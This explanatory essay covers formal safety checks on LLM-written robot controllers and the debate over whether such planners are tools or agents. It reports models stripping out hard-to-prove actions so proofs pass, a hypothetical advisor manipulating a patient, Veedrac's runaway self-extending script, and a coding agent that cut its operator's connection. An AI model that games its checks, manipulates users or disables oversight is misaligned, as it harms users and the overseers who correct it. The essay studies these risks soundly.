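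Yang and colleagues also prove that verified programs remain safe when run one after another if no transition between them breaks a rule. When they trained the model on 100 programs that had passed the check, its chance of writing compliant programs for other robots rose by an average of 30 percent.

The guarantee covers only programs whose code structures the conversion has rules for. The conversion also treats each function call as one step, so the guarantee doesn't cover events during a call, such as a pedestrian stepping out during a long driving command.

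A program that is proved safe may still do its task poorly. *MAGS* (Wu, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) used language models to translate 20 robot-arm programs into Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and repair them until the checker accepted a proof of safety. All 20 programs were proved safe, and none caused a collision or left the permitted area in simulation. But none did its task as well as the original program, because the models had often removed actions that were hard to prove safe. When the researchers added simple definitions of success, 11 of the 20 performed as well as the originals. Each proof took 68 minutes and cost $10.17 on average.

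The steel-mill controllers show a less obvious version of this problem. Siboni and colleagues proved three safety properties for all 174 controllers, including that they never roll a slab too thin. Yet the best controller failed to finish 5 of 42 unfamiliar jobs. In one, it had to reach 2 mm and got to 5.400015 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was just over the mill's 3.4 mm limit for one pass, so the controller skipped its finishing step and requested a cut of 0.5 mm. The simulator ignores cuts below 1 mm, so the controller repeated the request until the job ended. A rule requiring a cut of at least 1 mm whenever one is possible would have caught this.

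The audit tool itself had faults. At first it reported proofs for 63 controllers that a thicker slab always gets at least as large a cut, but those proofs relied on outdated values for code the tool couldn't translate. Once fixed, the tool could prove this for none of them, and random tests found 13 controllers that broke the rule.

*Reachability analysis* computes every position a robot could reach, given its motion and possible errors. Suppose a cart at 20 cm is programmed to drive at 10 cm per second for three seconds, and its real speed may be off by up to 1 cm per second. It could end up anywhere between 47 and 53 cm, so a wall at 52 cm makes the plan unsafe, even though the cart would probably stop at 50 cm.

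*Safe LLM-Controlled Robots with Formal Guarantees via Reachability Analysis* (Hafez, Naderi Akhormeh and colleagues, 2025) applies reachability analysis to short lists of speed and steering commands from GPT-4o, and estimates the possible errors from recorded motion. If the area the robot could reach touches an obstacle, the software adjusts the commands, and if that fails, it falls back on an earlier plan that ends in a stop. The analysis took between 0.04 and 0.22 seconds, depending on the number of obstacles and commands, and the robot had no collisions in the tests. The guarantee assumes that obstacles stand still, the robot senses all of them at once, errors stay within known bounds, and the robot can always brake to a safe stop.

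### When the detector is wrong

Suppose the outdoor robot runs the corrected program at dusk:

```
while pedestrian_observed():
    stop()
velocity_publisher()
```

A person in dark clothes is standing two metres ahead, and the detector misses them, so `pedestrian_observed()` returns false.

| Check | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed functions | The program text | Pass |
| Model checker | The program and the pedestrian rule | Pass |
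| Speed limit | A command of 0.5 m/s, with a limit of 1 m/s | Pass |
| Runtime monitor | The same detector, which reports nobody | Pass |

The robot drives towards the person because a reading is false. The code has no error, and the proof is still valid, because it covers what the program does with each reading and not whether the reading is true. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) says more generally that a proven plan is correct only relative to its rules, its model of what actions do, and the link between its symbols and real things, the last of which failed in this example.

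Running a person detector more often may not help, because a detector that misses someone in poor light will probably miss them again a moment later. A laser scanner that can trigger the brakes directly would be more useful, because it measures distance and does not depend on daylight.

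## Does a planner that outputs a controller count as an agent?

Reviewing a program protects people only if somebody can decide not to run it. People concerned with the risks of advanced AI have disagreed since at least 2012 about how much safety that decision provides. Some prefer to build *tools*, which show a person a plan, rather than *agents*, which carry plans out. A language model that writes the cart's `while` loop resembles a tool because it outputs only text, but that text is a program that drives the cart.

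Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed the distinction between tools and agents in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a charity that worked on risks from AI. Both begin by calculating which action would score highest on some measure, given the data they have. A tool then displays that action, its likely effects and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries the action out. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it.

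*Tools versus agents*, an early restatement of the idea, describes a hypothetical system told to prevent human suffering. The system comes up with two plans: kill everyone, or cure all diseases and make everyone young and immortal. If the first plan scores higher, an agent carries it out, while a tool only outputs it, so a person can read it and reject it.

Karnofsky's argument for tools is that intelligence seems to involve listing and scoring possible actions before taking any of them. If so, programmers can keep the scoring step and have the program explain the highest-scoring action instead of executing it. Neither step then contains an instruction to maximize anything in the world, so he saw no reason to expect the explanation to be deceptive.

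In a robot system, the replacement can be very small. The harness in *Code as Policies* passes the model's program to Python's `exec` function. If the harness printed the program and waited for approval, the same model with the same prompt would be a tool. By Karnofsky's distinction, then, whether the system is an agent depends on what the harness does with the model's output.

### Explaining a plan is also an action

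Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the charity, replied that year that software has to choose its explanations by some criterion, which can select harmful ones. Suppose a patient wants the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the system gives whatever answer leads to that result. It might convince the patient that they will soon die, because a patient who despairs and dies no longer has the disease. Yudkowsky did not deny that tools might be somewhat safer, but argued that designing a safe one takes much the same expertise as designing a safe agent.

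*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) offers a partial answer, which is to score advice by the result it would have if the person followed it, regardless of how likely they are to follow it. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if followed and nothing otherwise. A frank description persuades half of its readers to follow the plan, and a slanted one persuades 90%. Scored by expected result, the frank description gets 5 points and the slanted one gets 9. Under Drexler's criterion both get 10, so slanting the description doesn't raise its score.

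This works only if advice affects the world solely through people who follow it. The report to the patient, however, does harm as soon as the patient reads it. Drexler also accepts that a plan may meet its stated objective in a perverse way, and that competition may favour systems whose advice is appealing but bad.

Yudkowsky's other objection was that people can't check the most useful plans. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, could recommend a pawn move, but the full reason for the move was a tree of billions of possible move sequences. The 66,000-line library for RoboDojo is similarly hard to review. Drexler's answer is to have other AI systems criticize each proposal and predict what people would object to. The model checker that found the second pedestrian is a modest example of such help, although it can check only rules that somebody has written down.

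### Planning as a bounded service

Drexler proposes more broadly that we picture advanced AI as *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of systems that each perform a bounded task, rather than as a single mind with goals. One of these tasks is developing new services. Some of the services may be agents, but they are products of the collection and do not drive its progress.

His example of planning is engineering design. One component talks with the client and another turns the client's wishes into specifications. The core then proposes, simulates and scores designs, keeps useful ones in a library, and uses experience from finished products to improve later designs. No component has the task of optimizing its own structure or the state of the world as a whole.

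Coding agents that write robot programs already work much like the services Drexler describes. They draft a controller, test it, revise it and sometimes store it for reuse. In Drexler's terms, the planner is a design service and the controller is its product. The controller may respond to its surroundings fifty times a second, but its responsiveness doesn't give the planner any wider goal.

Drexler's description fits a system that writes a drawer-closing program and then stops. It is less reassuring about a system whose task is broad or whose designers have not enforced the limits. Drexler recognizes this and treats the conditions that would keep a collection of services from behaving like an agent as a subject for further study.

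### Would people keep approving the plans?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern argued that tools will lose out to agents even if tools are safer. The economic part of the argument starts from the time that human approval takes. If people account for a fraction $h$ of the time a process needs, and the rest becomes $s$ times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

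$$\frac{1}{h + (1-h)/s}$$

which can never exceed $1/h$. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system, even an infinitely fast algorithm can only double its speed. Users also want results more than advice. They would rather arrive at their destination than receive directions to it, and those who do follow directions gradually stop checking them. Yudkowsky had likewise pointed out that a car doesn't ask the driver before it applies stability control.

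Drexler accepts that machines will take over fast, tactical decisions such as guiding a missile. But he expects people to keep the strategic ones, because there is more time to make them, and because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from.

A frozen controller fits this division well. If a person spends 20 minutes reviewing a program that then runs a thousand times, the review adds 1.2 seconds per run and no longer slows each movement. But unlike Karnofsky's driver, who judges one route, the reviewer judges a rule for choosing movements, so the approval also covers movements the reviewer has never seen, in situations the reviewer may not have imagined.

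Gwern also argues that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system learns more efficiently if it can choose which data to collect, which experiments to run and how long to compute. An agent can also do anything a tool can by taking no action except communicating, so the best agent should perform at least as well as the best tool. The argument assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. It also covers only performance, so an agent could outperform a tool and still be more dangerous.

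Robot programming supports the claim about learning. In Merler and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 5 wrote far better programs when it could try them out first. The trials took place in a simulator, however, where they could not damage anything. Karnofsky had allowed for something similar, suggesting that a tool could have a fixed set of safe actions for gathering data and gain more freedom as each kind of action proved reliable. Practice in a simulator is less useful when the simulator differs from reality, as it probably did for the charger program in *ACE-CaP-0*.

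### A model with no aims writes a program that acts

Veedrac's story *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022) is about a language model that seems safe by design because it only predicts text, has no wants, keeps no memory between answers, and can't think for longer than the equivalent of about ten seconds. Its owner asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. The owner then asks for a better way, and it replies with a short shell script.

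The script prompts the model for a list of ideas. For each idea, it prompts the model for code to carry the idea out, then runs that code. The owner reads the script and decides not to run it. Veedrac then describes what might have happened if the owner had run it. The script might have crashed or placed a dozen unwanted orders. Or one of the model's answers might have added a way to coordinate the other programs. Later answers could have improved on this until a growing network of programs was pursuing paperclips with all the computing power it could reach.

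Veedrac points out that nobody gave the model a goal of its own. Training made it good at finding effective answers, and a program that acts is often a very effective answer. The title's metaphor means that the danger comes from the search for highly effective answers, and that agents are one way it reaches the world.

The script could lead to disaster only if several assumptions hold. Somebody has to run the code, which seemed careless in 2022 but is now normal for coding agents. The script must also be able to call the model again and reach the internet or other computers. A frozen program in a sandbox can do neither. Finally, the model's code has to work well enough that errors do not stop the process, which the success of recent coding agents makes much more plausible.

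The most speculative assumption is that separate answers, each produced without memory of the others, would build a coordinated system that keeps extending itself. Veedrac describes this happening but gives little reason to think it likely. The script is also a poor controller because it is open-loop with respect to its goal. It loops through a list of ideas and never checks how many paperclips have arrived. A later program would have to add that feedback.

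In the comments on the story, one reader objected that a system has to keep thinking while it carries out a plan, so it is misleading to imagine all the planning happening before the agency begins. Veedrac answered that the story doesn't depend on a complete plan, because the model produces each step on demand. The distinction was between being able to think of a good next action and taking it. The same division exists in a robot, where the generated program computes an action and the harness sends it to the motors.

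The story gives good reason to doubt that a system is safe merely because its model has no aims, but it doesn't show that every generated program is a step towards an agent. A program that closes a drawer and makes no further model calls can't start the process Veedrac describes.

### Three properties of a thermostat

Much of the disagreement comes from using "agent" for three properties that can occur separately: reacting to observations, reaching a goal under varied conditions, and changing strategy when the system's actions start to have different effects.

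A lamp with a motion sensor reacts to observations but does not steer towards any outcome. A thermostat set to 20 °C does, because it brings the room back to about 20 °C whether the cold comes from an open window or a winter night. But if somebody changes the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will switch it on at 18 °C and keep it on as the room gets colder. Its rule of switching on the heater when the room is too cold works only if the heater produces heat, and the thermostat cannot revise that rule.

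*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. A firm that sets its prices to make a profit is an agent under this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly is not an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

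Their main example is a mouse that chooses to go left or right on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, it finds the cheese with probability

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70$$

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.30. Now suppose the ice changes so that $p = 0.25$ and the mouse usually slips. The two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change should choose left. If it does, its choice depended on the consequences.

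The formal test also checks whether the system is changing its behaviour for some unrelated reason. The experimenter removes every effect of the choice, for example by making the mouse's position independent of it. If changes elsewhere, such as moving the cheese, still alter how the mouse chooses, the mouse is not responding to the consequences of its choice.

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, but the thermostat and its designers together are, because the designers would have built it differently if turning on the heater cooled the room. Kenton and colleagues make a similar point about reinforcement learning. The training process counts as an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the resulting frozen policy generally does not.

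### Reversing the cart's motor

The same test works on the cart. If somebody swaps two wires, `drive` moves the cart backwards, away from a target 100 cm ahead. The fixed sequence drives for ten seconds and stops 100 cm behind the start. A closed-loop program with a position sensor does worse, because it drives until the cart reaches the target and so never stops. Like the thermostat, it uses feedback well until the effect of its action reverses.

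If a coding agent revises the program between runs, the two together meet the definition of an agent, even if the program alone does not. For example, the coding agent reads in the log that the cart's position fell while the motor was running, so it reverses the command, and the next run ends on the target. This also works if the program is a fixed sequence that doesn't respond to the cart's surroundings during a run, since the coding agent can change "drive forwards for ten seconds" to "drive backwards for ten seconds". Whether a program is closed-loop is therefore a separate question from whether it belongs to an agent.

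A frozen program can also test the effect of its own actions:

```
direction = 1
while gap() > 0.5:                     # cm from cart to target
    before = gap()
    drive(direction, seconds = 0.1)    # 1 cm
    if gap() > before:                 # the move made it worse
        direction = -direction
stop()
```

With the wires swapped, the first command increases the gap from 100 to 101 cm. The program reverses the direction, and the cart reaches the target 101 commands later.

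| System | Uses observations during a run | Reaches a target that moves during a run | Adapts to the reversed motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sequence | No | No | No |
| Fixed sequence and coding agent | No | No | Yes, in the next run |
| Frozen closed-loop program | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frozen program that tests its direction | Yes | Yes | Yes, during the run |
| Closed-loop program and coding agent | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the next run |

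Whether the program that tests its direction is an agent depends on what counts as its policy. If the policy is the rule currently in use, "drive forwards" or "drive backwards", it changed when the wires were swapped, but it did not change if the policy is the whole program. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their verdicts depend on which variables the modeller includes. The coding agent is ambiguous in the same way, because its language model has frozen weights but writes a different program when given a different log.

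*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) criticizes the definition because it identifies an agent in the mouse example only when the modeller includes separate variables for the rules behind each event, although the models with and without those variables are essentially the same. The paper instead proposes a graded measure based on how well assuming a goal predicts what a system does. The frozen closed-loop program would probably score fairly high on this measure as long as the motor works normally, because assuming that it is trying to reach the target predicts nearly all its movements.

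The older positions also differ on these systems. For Karnofsky, a model that prints any of these programs for a person to judge is a tool, and a system that executes the program itself is an agent. Drexler would see a design service improving a product, and would consider how narrow the task is and who chooses it. Gwern's argument implies that neither arrangement would last, because users would drop the approval step and let the system revise its own programs. Veedrac would care less about the label than about how powerful a program the model can find.

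For supervision, whether the program is frozen or a coding agent keeps rewriting it matters more than whether the system is called an "agent". A frozen program may do harm, but it can't develop a new way around a speed limit or a stop button, so a review of its code remains valid as long as the code and the functions it calls stay the same. A coding agent may adapt to the controls as well as to the task, as did the one that cut off its operator's connection in Elmaaroufi and colleagues' early runs. Reviewers can learn little about such an agent's next program from its current one, so they also have to know what the agent can change and how it is scored.
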